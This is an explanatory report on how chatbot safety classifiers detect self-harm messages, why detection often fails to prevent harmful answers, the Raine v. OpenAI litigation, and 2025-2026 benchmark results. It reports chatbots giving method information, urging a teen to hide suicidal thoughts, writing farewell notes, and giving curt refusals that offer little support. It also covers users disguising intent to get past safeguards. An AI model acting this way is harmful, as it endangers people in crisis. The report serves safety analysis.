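# Chatbot safety filters and self-harm: why detected risk does not always stop harmful answers

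## What checks does a message about self-harm pass through?

Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the US and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, or look up a local line in the Find a Helpline directory. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini add safety filters to the underlying language model. This software scans what users write and what the model answers, and it can trigger a helpline notice, a review or a block. Self-harm is one of the subjects the filters cover, and it comes up often. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) estimate that millions of people use chatbots for mental health support, including up to one in eight adolescents in the US. Lawsuits allege that chatbots have given harmful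 answers to people whose messages the filters had already flagged.

Suppose a user's message opens with a disclosure, meaning a statement that the person is in distress or thinking of suicide or self-harm. The message then asks for method information, meaning practical detail that would help someone carry out self-harm. In a typical product, one classifier scores this message, the model writes an answer, and another classifier scores the answer. The product may also show a helpline, switch to a different model, alert someone or block the answer. This route is a composite. Saltz and Leibowicz found that companies are much more willing to publish their policies on self-harm than to document how they detect it.

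### Scoring the message

A classifier is a model that reads text or images and gives a score for how likely they are to fall in a category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers, documents one that the company offers free of charge. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, three of which concern self-harm:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
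| self-harm/intent | A speaker who says that they are harming themselves or intend to |
| self-harm/instructions | Content that encourages self-harm, or gives instructions or advice on how to do it |

A threshold is the score at which a system takes a set action, such as logging, warning or blocking. A flag is a record that a score passed some threshold. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the first score produces a flag. A flag doesn't block content by itself. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and "not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer might use them to filter content, or only to log it or queue it for human review.

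The first half of the hypothetical message clearly fits the intent category. The second half asks for instructions but contains none, so by the wording of the definition it need not score high for instructions. An answer that gives method information does belong under instructions, even if it expresses no distress. Recognising a person at risk and recognising a dangerous answer are therefore separate tasks, and a classifier can be better at one than the other.

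OpenAI's figures suggest, though not conclusively, that its classifier recognises self-harm intent better than self-harm instructions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores for text of 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. The measure combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the classifier catches) across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Scores tend to fall when a category is rare in the test data, so some of the difference may come from the mix of examples. The tests date from September 2024.

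Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces false negatives (concerning messages missed) but increases false positives (harmless messages flagged). In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's classifier on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them describing a mental health crisis. They counted 1 false positive and 523 false negatives. The second number overstates the classifier's weakness, because the crises included abuse, neglect and psychosis, for which it has no category. On another set of 794 messages, all from a collection on suicide and self-harm, it caught 88% of the concerning messages and passed 90% of the harmless ones. Most of the authors work for Verily, a health technology company whose rival filter caught more cases in both tests, and they tested only single messages.

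Even at 90% accuracy, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when real cases are rare. Nelson and colleagues considered a setting in which 2% of messages are concerning, or 200 in every 10,000. A classifier with the accuracy measured on the second set would catch about 176 of those 200, but it would also flag about 990 harmless messages, so roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-step check for self-harm content. Small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss little, pick out relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it against a detailed policy. In some circumstances, this review runs in the background so that the user does not have to wait. An early flag in such a system means only that a message or answer deserves a closer look, and the conversation may continue in the meantime.

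### Writing the answer and scoring it

The model reads the same message. Its safety training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, without using a score or threshold. The chatbot may refuse to answer or engage. It may give a crisis referral, which directs the user to a helpline, an emergency service or a trusted person. It may also give a safe completion, which withholds the dangerous part of what the user requested and helps with the rest. For the hypothetical message, a good answer would leave out the method information, respond to the distress and tell the person where to get help.

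In December 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described two ways of shaping answers to messages about self-harm. One is the system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The other is reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for suitable answers.

Safety filters work largely separately from the model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for businesses that build on Gemini, describes them as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks an answer, the system deletes the text and gives the model no feedback. A classifier may therefore flag a disclosure about self-harm while the model answers the question that came with it.

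Checking the model's answer is the last chance to catch a harmful one. OpenAI's service scores the user's input and the model's output separately, and a developer can hold the answer back until both results arrive. If the application streams the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete. The scores also need interpreting, because a good refusal can trigger a flag just by discussing self-harm.

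According to Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the standard Gemini service for developers, the adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. An answer that is unlikely to be unsafe can therefore get through even if the possible harm is severe. Google Cloud's version scores probability and severity separately, and its default blocking method uses both. Neither service has an adjustable filter named for self-harm, and the nearest category is "dangerous content". In both services, the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models, so preventing harmful answers depends on the model's training unless a developer turns the filters on. These settings apply to other companies' products built on Gemini, not to Google's own Gemini app.

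### The layers OpenAI described in August 2025

The fullest early account of a consumer chatbot's safeguards came from OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post of 26 August, the company listed these layers in ChatGPT:

| Layer | When it applies | What OpenAI said happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | A user writes about wanting to hurt themselves | The model withholds instructions, acknowledges the person's feelings and steers them towards help |
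| Crisis referral | A user expresses suicidal intent | The model gives a helpline or a directory of helplines, depending on the country |
| Answer classifiers | An answer goes against the model's safety training | The system blocks the answer automatically, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users |
| Image block | A generated image contains self-harm | The system blocks the image for everyone, with stronger protections for minors |
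| Break reminder | A session runs very long | ChatGPT suggests a break |
| Human review | A user is planning to harm other people | A small team reviews the conversation, can ban the account and may tell the police of an imminent threat |

The automatic blocks in the list applied to what ChatGPT produced, so none of them stopped a conversation because of what the user had disclosed. There are good reasons not to cut off someone who has just asked for help, but this meant that a user who disclosed a risk was protected only if the model answered well or a classifier caught the bad answer. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how severe content was, and that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations.

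In its post, OpenAI described human review only for threats to others. Every layer it described for people at risk of harming themselves was automatic. OpenAI also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### How the companies describe their layers now

OpenAI has since involved people in some self-harm cases. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes alerts that OpenAI sends in rare cases to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, after automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It also describes a router that can send parts of a conversation to another model when they show acute distress.

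In 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to adults who nominate a friend, relative or carer in advance (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a brief notice without a chat transcript. OpenAI still trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to show local helplines.

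A documented check may still not work. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts and wrote openly in them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. The parent accounts received no alerts.

OpenAI now also tests the model's own behaviour apart from the safeguards around it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released that September, describes tests using difficult multi-turn conversations about self-harm, which are exchanges of several messages where earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. These conversations can contain indirect requests, which look ordinary alone but are dangerous given what the user said earlier. Typically no single message in the tests revealed the user's intent, so a filter that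 scores messages one by one would miss it. OpenAI ran the tests with and without "safety context", a newer safeguard that brings together warning signs from across a user's conversations.

Anthropic's main product safeguard is a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not Claude. Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That choice is easier for a banner than for a block because a user can dismiss the banner. After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours.

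Google takes a similar approach in the Gemini app, with a more persistent notice. *An update on our mental health work*, by Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), describes a one-touch panel that appears when Gemini recognises a potential crisis and lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. The update also describes training Gemini to encourage people to seek help and to avoid validating urges to self-harm, but it does not describe an automatic block on answers.

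### The detection-to-action gap

The detection-to-action gap occurs when a system detects signs of self-harm risk but still gives the user harmful material or fails to direct them to help. The second failure may happen when the chatbot only refuses the request, or continues as though the user had disclosed nothing.

If a classifier flags a message about self-harm and the product shows a helpline, but the answer below it contains method information, the system has detected the risk without preventing a harmful answer. If the model refuses the request but offers no help, it withholds the method information and leaves a person in distress without support. A false negative is a different failure, because the system has not detected any risk to act on. Flagging a message without blocking it is not always a failure, since a safe completion with a crisis referral can be the right response.

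California law addresses both forms. According to a California Assembly analysis of existing law, the operator of a companion chatbot must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Anthropic's published protocol has the same two aims, but the banner is the only product step it ties to detection. By that account, keeping method information out of the answer depends on how Anthropic has trained Claude to respond.

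## What do the court cases show about messages that were flagged but not acted on?

The most detailed public claims about flagged messages that were not acted on come from *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California student, in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the day OpenAI published its list of ChatGPT's safeguards. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and neither account has been tested at trial.

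### The flag counts in Raine v. OpenAI

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They also allege that ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, and that OpenAI had loosened its guidelines on self-harm before he died.

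The complaint says that OpenAI's moderation technology analysed every message and uploaded image, and that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%. Subtraction gives the number in each band:

| Confidence score | Flagged messages | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% |
| Above 50% and up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| 50% or below | 196 | 52% |

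These scores estimate how likely a message is to contain self-harm content, not how much danger Adam was in. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or below, so the threshold for a flag can't have been higher than 50%. Some of the 377 may therefore be false positives, though the 23 that scored above 90% are less likely to be.

According to Edelson PC, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Some of that rise probably reflects heavier use. The same complaint says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. At that rate, 20 flags a week is about one for every 100 chats, so the share of his messages that drew a flag may have changed much less than the number did. The number still matters because 20 worrying messages a week give a system more to act on than two, whatever else the person writes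 about.

The complaint says that twice in the weeks before Adam's death, the system correctly recognised evidence of self-harm in photographs he uploaded. It gives no scores for those photographs, so the chatbot model itself may have recognised the self-harm, rather than a classifier. But his last image, uploaded on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm on OpenAI's Moderation API, the company's free public classifier. If that score is right, the image was a false negative, and a rule that blocked every high score would have let it through. The parents respond that the system had months of earlier messages as context.

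The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam. They say that OpenAI could have ended conversations, redirected him to safety resources or sent his messages for human review, and they point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. They also say that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for signs of growing distress. They allege that this analysis "would have revealed" warning signs in Adam's chats, but they do not allege that anyone ran it on his account.

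### What the counts leave open

It is unclear when the scores were produced. Edelson PC writes that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's conversations "in real-time" and presents the counts as what those systems recorded, but the passage cites no log or exhibit. The parents' lawyers could instead have calculated the scores after Adam's death, since the parents found the conversations on his devices and anyone with a transcript can run it through the Moderation API. The complaint attributes the score for the last image to that API by name, which is consistent with a later calculation but doesn't prove it. ChatGPT's internal classifiers may also differ from the public one, so scores calculated later might not match what ChatGPT's own checks produced at the time.

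What the flags can prove depends on when the scores were calculated. If OpenAI's systems produced them while Adam was writing, and harmful answers followed, the case is an example of the detection-to-action gap. If his parents' lawyers calculated them afterwards, they show that OpenAI had a classifier that could pick out many of his messages, but not whether ChatGPT was using it. A court could hold either against OpenAI, but the fixes would differ. In the first case, ChatGPT would need to act on the flags. In the second, OpenAI might first need to run the classifier during conversations.

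The parents have some evidence that the risk was recognized that doesn't depend on the scores. They quote replies in which, they allege, ChatGPT acknowledged that Adam was suicidal and still gave him practical help. Such replies come from the conversation itself, so they could not have been calculated later, and they would show that the model responded to the risk in words, regardless of what the classifiers did.

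The complaint also doesn't identify who wrote the 377 flagged messages. Edelson PC counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The flags outnumber Adam's own mentions, which could mean that the classifier picked up distress he expressed in other words, or that some of the flagged text was ChatGPT's. A flag on one of Adam's messages would be a sign that he was at risk, but a flag on one of ChatGPT's could mark either a harmful answer or a good one that mentioned suicide. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions could also include some from good answers, so they aren't a count of harmful ones.

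The complaint also doesn't divide the flags by type, so readers can't tell how many were for disclosures of self-harm intent and how many were for instructions on self-harm methods.

Finally, it is unclear what a flag was supposed to do. The parents say that OpenAI chose not to use its ability to intervene in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but they don't identify a score at which OpenAI's own rules required ChatGPT to block an answer. OpenAI's August 2025 post described automatic blocks on some of ChatGPT's answers but none on users' disclosures. If all 377 flags were on Adam's messages, a system built that way could have logged every one and continued the conversation as designed, and the problem would be the design. If some of the flags were on answers above a blocking threshold, the block itself failed.

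An internal log could resolve most of this if it recorded, for each score, the time, who wrote the text, the category, the threshold and any action that followed.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in a court filing on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause it. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about several risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that dated from years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT, according to the company, that people around him ignored him when he reached out to them.

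In the filing, OpenAI also attributed the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarised the company's argument that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

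OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. That is compatible with the parents' central allegation, because a chatbot can give someone a helpline number in one answer and method information in another. But it weakens any claim that ChatGPT did nothing in response to Adam's disclosures. Determining how many of those referrals followed flagged messages, and what else the same answers contained, would require the transcripts.

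The argument about circumvention also depends on the order of events. If Adam hid his intentions and the system had no other sign of them, a harmful answer followed a false negative. If he had already disclosed suicidal thoughts, his later questions were indirect requests, and the system had enough information to treat them as suspect. If the messages were scored during the conversations, the flag counts support the second account. The terms of use are a weak response to this point, because the safeguards are meant to protect people who discuss self-harm with the chatbot, even when doing so breaks the rules.

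OpenAI and the parents also disagree about how representative the published excerpts are. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In an update that December, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision about what to release.

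Suicide seldom has a single cause. The history OpenAI describes may be accurate, but it does not settle whether the company's safeguards worked. A harmful answer poses a greater risk to a person with long-standing risk factors. The relevant evidence about flagged messages is what the system detected and what it did next.

### Where the litigation stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* (*Order Re*, 2026). Coordination allows a single California judge to handle similar cases from different counties. OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime, challenges to the complaints could not go ahead. The parties also could not file motions over discovery, the stage at which each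 side must hand over evidence, so any dispute over access to OpenAI's internal logs had to wait.

The state's Judicial Council then placed the cases in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, the cases all concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Adam used it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

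Neither judge's order decided whether ChatGPT's safeguards had failed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

Before a court considers the flags, it may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability law applies to products. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over another teenager's suicide. The judge let several claims proceed and treated the company's app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but if they follow its reasoning, the plaintiffs could argue that a threshold,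 or the lack of a blocking rule, is also a design feature. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. According to the same article, discovery and expert analysis may show which extra safeguards were feasible.

State governments have also brought cases. The Florida Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (2026) in a Highlands County court on 1 June. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*,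 presents this as a sign that state scrutiny is moving from social media to AI.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice, and encouraging delusions. They want civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had added protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders, and would cooperate with states on industry-wide policy.

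These claims depend more on what OpenAI said and knew about its safeguards than on the cause of any one death. They could therefore reveal different evidence than *Raine*, such as internal estimates of how often the filters fail. A company that advertised a safeguard while its own tests showed frequent failures would be in a weaker position than one that had no such results.

### Why lawsuits can't supply a failure rate

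A verified transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a harmful answer. Together with the matching logs, it can also prove that the system flagged the risk first. One such case is enough to refute the claim that detection always leads to a safe answer. Calculating a failure rate requires counting how many times the system detected a risk and how many of those detections were followed by a harmful answer.

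*Raine* doesn't provide that rate even for one user. The 377 flags might be the denominator, if they were real-time flags on Adam's own messages. The complaint doesn't report how many of them ChatGPT followed with method information, how many with a crisis referral and how many with both. Experts with the full transcripts could count these, but the result would describe only one person's conversations over about seven months.

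The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails users at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Dividing 33 cases by that number would give a tiny but meaningless figure, because most of those users never disclose a risk of self-harm. Many failures also never reach a court. Adam's parents learned of his conversations only because they searched his devices, and a person who gets a harmful answer but comes to no harm has little reason to sue. The complaints also leave out people whom ChatGPT steered towards help, and some of the allegations may be wrong.

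OpenAI could estimate how often flagged conversations get harmful answers by having clinicians judge the answers in a random sample from its own records. Outsiders without access to those records can instead send a chatbot a fixed set of messages and calculate the share of answers that are harmful. Such tests can also cover current models, whereas the coordinated cases centre on GPT-4o.

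## How often do chatbots still supply harmful material to users at risk?

In tests published in 2026, the share of harmful answers or conversations ranged from 0.26% to 100%, depending on the chatbot, the conversation and what the testers counted as harm. Most of the newest general-purpose models now almost never encourage suicide outright, but they often still help with related tasks, such as writing a farewell note.

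### Tests that send one message at a time

In an early comparison published on 26 August 2025, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide that clinical experts had rated by risk. According to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*, ChatGPT was the most likely of the three to answer high-risk questions directly, while Claude was the most likely to answer medium-risk and low-risk ones directly. ChatGPT's result was more worrying, because someone who asks a low-risk question may be better served by facts than by a refusal. Live Science then tried the study's questions itself and got detailed replies to some that the experts considered very high-risk.

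A later and larger study, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., June 2026), tested five models on 2,044 messages from public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis, 19% showed suicidal thoughts and 7% concerned self-harm. The researchers sent each message to each model three times, with no earlier conversation or added instructions, and collected 30,660 answers.

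GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, graded every answer three times on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The criteria came from a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience of mental health problems. The researchers counted an answer as harmful only if all three grades were 1. GPT-4o mini was also one of the five models tested, but it gave its own answers the lowest average grade, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured them.

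| Model | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates are low mainly because most of the messages were harmless, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for a user at risk. Self-harm messages made up only 7% of the test, but they led to about 73 of Grok 4 Fast's roughly 171 harmful answers.

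The rates also depend on the cut-off. If an average grade of 2.3 or lower counts as a failure, 28% of Grok 4 Fast's answers to self-harm messages failed, as did 13% of Llama 4 Scout's.

When these two models answered harmfully, they typically began with a short caution and then gave practical detail. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the caution creates an illusion of safety, and that a user in crisis may even read it as validation.

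GPT-4o mini often told people in distress that it was sorry but could not help, and added a generic suggestion to see a professional. These replies gave no information about methods, but they offered little support. About 27% of its answers to messages about suicidal thoughts scored in the middle of the scale, often for this reason. GPT-5 nano did better by giving regional helplines and simple ways to cope in the moment.

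All five models had trouble with requests for information with no stated intent. They were more likely to answer these neutrally and factually, even though models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. Some of these requests are innocent, and a single message often doesn't contain enough information to tell which. The five models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small or fast versions, so the figures are a poor guide to today's main chatbots.

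### Transluce's 50,000 simulated conversations

Testing one message at a time can't show how a chatbot handles most indirect requests. The largest of the 2026 tests used whole conversations. On 31 August, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users and 77 model variants. The variants were released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

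Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them as difficult edge cases. The conversations contained over a million messages, with roughly ten from each side per conversation. Transluce ran the same users against each model, so it could compare versions and developers under the same conditions, which is impossible with real users.

Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, some helpful and some harmful. Transluce defined these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory and clinicians know less about their effects.

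In tests through the developer interface, Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. These models also did much more to connect users with human support than earlier ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The wide range among the newest models shows that a recently released model is not necessarily safe.

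### Why help with tasks persists

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction or other creative work about suicide when details in the conversation suggested it might be about the user's own death. Transluce also found a few cases where models gave practical help with preparing for death, such as writing farewell notes to loved ones.

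In Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that most models missed the signs of distress around such tasks. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," she said. Missing the distress is a false negative. But Axios also reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response, as when a model urges someone to seek support and then writes the note anyway. The model has then responded to the risk but still supplied the material, which is the detection-to-action gap.

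A test that only checks for a helpline number would pass an answer that also contains harmful material. Transluce scored each behaviour separately, so it could record both the referral and the harmful help. Axios described these mixed answers as an improvement on older models, which more often gave harmful material with no safety message. That seems right, but the older models set a very low standard, and the mixed answers still give people the harmful material they asked for.

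Creative writing is harder to judge, and Transluce calls it a grey area. People write about suicide for many reasons, including grief and recovery, but a story can also be a way to rehearse a real suicide. Schwettmann told Axios that, during the research, a friend shared fiction Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

Filters built to catch method information may not help much with farewell notes, which need not contain any and so could fall outside a category such as OpenAI's self-harm/instructions. A note might score high for intent, but so might a harmless passage in a novel. Whether the chatbot writes the note will often depend on how well the model interprets the rest of the conversation.

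### Whether the apps are safer than the models

Most outside testers use the developer interface, which may lack safeguards that a company adds to its own app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study the difference. Transluce found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were not generally safer.

This result is surprising, given how many extra safeguards the companies describe. It suggests that, for the behaviours Transluce tested, the app's extra safeguards mostly changed what appeared around the answer and had little effect on its content.

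Transluce could test GPT-4o and other models of its generation only through the developer interface, because they are no longer available in their developers' apps. The models may have behaved differently in the apps people used in 2024 and 2025, so the results can't establish how often ChatGPT failed when Adam Raine was using it.

Transluce's work also relied on the companies it was evaluating. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned user chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce never received the conversations, so it had to trust the companies' account of what real users write. It published a template of its legal agreements with the three companies, along with its transcripts and scoring rules, so outsiders can check much of the rest.

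### Role plays written by clinicians

Mpathic, a Seattle company, used clinicians instead of simulated users for the suicide benchmark it published in May 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, to include both open and subtle signs of risk. Trained psychologists held the conversations with six leading models. Mpathic then assessed how well each model detected and interpreted the risk, and whether its answers were helpful or harmful.

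Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful answers. A model can avoid harm without being helpful if it says very little. The models generally handled explicit risk well but hints less well. They did worse on a companion benchmark about eating disorders, where the signs of illness can look like ordinary talk about diet or fitness.

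Leading AI labs pay Mpathic to help improve how their models behave in high-risk conversations, so it benefits if they believe problems remain. It may also be reluctant to embarrass its clients. Neither interest makes the findings wrong, and the weakness with subtle signs matches findings by Transluce and by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues. However, a ranking of models doesn't show how often even the best ones failed.

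### Companion apps and general chatbots

Companion apps offer characters that act as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared two of these apps, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The team tested the public versions, with whatever filters the companies had in place.

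The study, published in October 2026, covers 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages of crisis, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and the other with an explicit plan. The researchers tested eight systems in 120 conversations each, counting three Character.AI characters (a friend, a therapist and a bullying "cheerleader") as separate systems.

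GPT-5.4 then read every chatbot turn and marked harmful behaviours of nine types. The types range from supplying method information to minimising the person's distress or taking the place of professional care. The researchers treated five or more marks in a conversation as a sign of intense harm:

| System | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
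| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the order of the last two models is uncertain because it is based on 20 conversations for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The companion apps became more dangerous when the simulated user had a plan. At that stage, 170 of their 240 conversations included at least one of three especially serious behaviours: glorifying or normalising suicide, moving the person closer to acting, or giving method information. The companion apps also gave far fewer crisis referrals than the general chatbots. Grok 4.3's rate of intense harm also rose, from 65% without a plan to 100% with one. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, which fits with safety training that responds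 most strongly to explicit danger.

Grok's result differs from Transluce's finding that newer models almost never facilitate suicide, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Transluce's summary is based on only some of the models it tested and refers to a narrower set of behaviours. Together, the studies show that newer models vary too much to be judged as one group.

The breadth of the nine types also explains why even the safest chatbots, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each had at least one harmful mark in nearly half of their conversations. Liao and colleagues interpret these marks as isolated misjudgements, and the averages support that interpretation. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 marks per conversation and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, compared with 15.1 for the companion apps.

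Some of the marks are debatable. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with how the study defined taking the place of professional care, and the researchers revised their scoring rules after the review. By the study's averages, this behaviour accounts for about a quarter of the marks against companion apps. Removing it would lower the apps' totals, but it wouldn't affect the 170 conversations with more serious behaviour.

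### The results side by side

| Test | What the chatbots received | What the testers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, August 2025 | Single questions, rated by risk | Direct answers | ChatGPT was the most likely to answer high-risk questions directly |
| Mpathic, May 2026 | 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns | Detection, interpretation and quality of response | Six models handled explicit risk better than subtle risk |
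| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, June 2026 | 2,044 single messages, each sent three times | Answers with the lowest grade three times out of three | 0.26% to 2.79% of all answers, and up to 17.5% for self-harm messages |
| Transluce, August 2026 | Over 50,000 simulated conversations | 14 helpful and harmful behaviours | Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but still helped with related tasks |
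| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns | Five or more harmful marks in a conversation | 10% to 92.5% of conversations |

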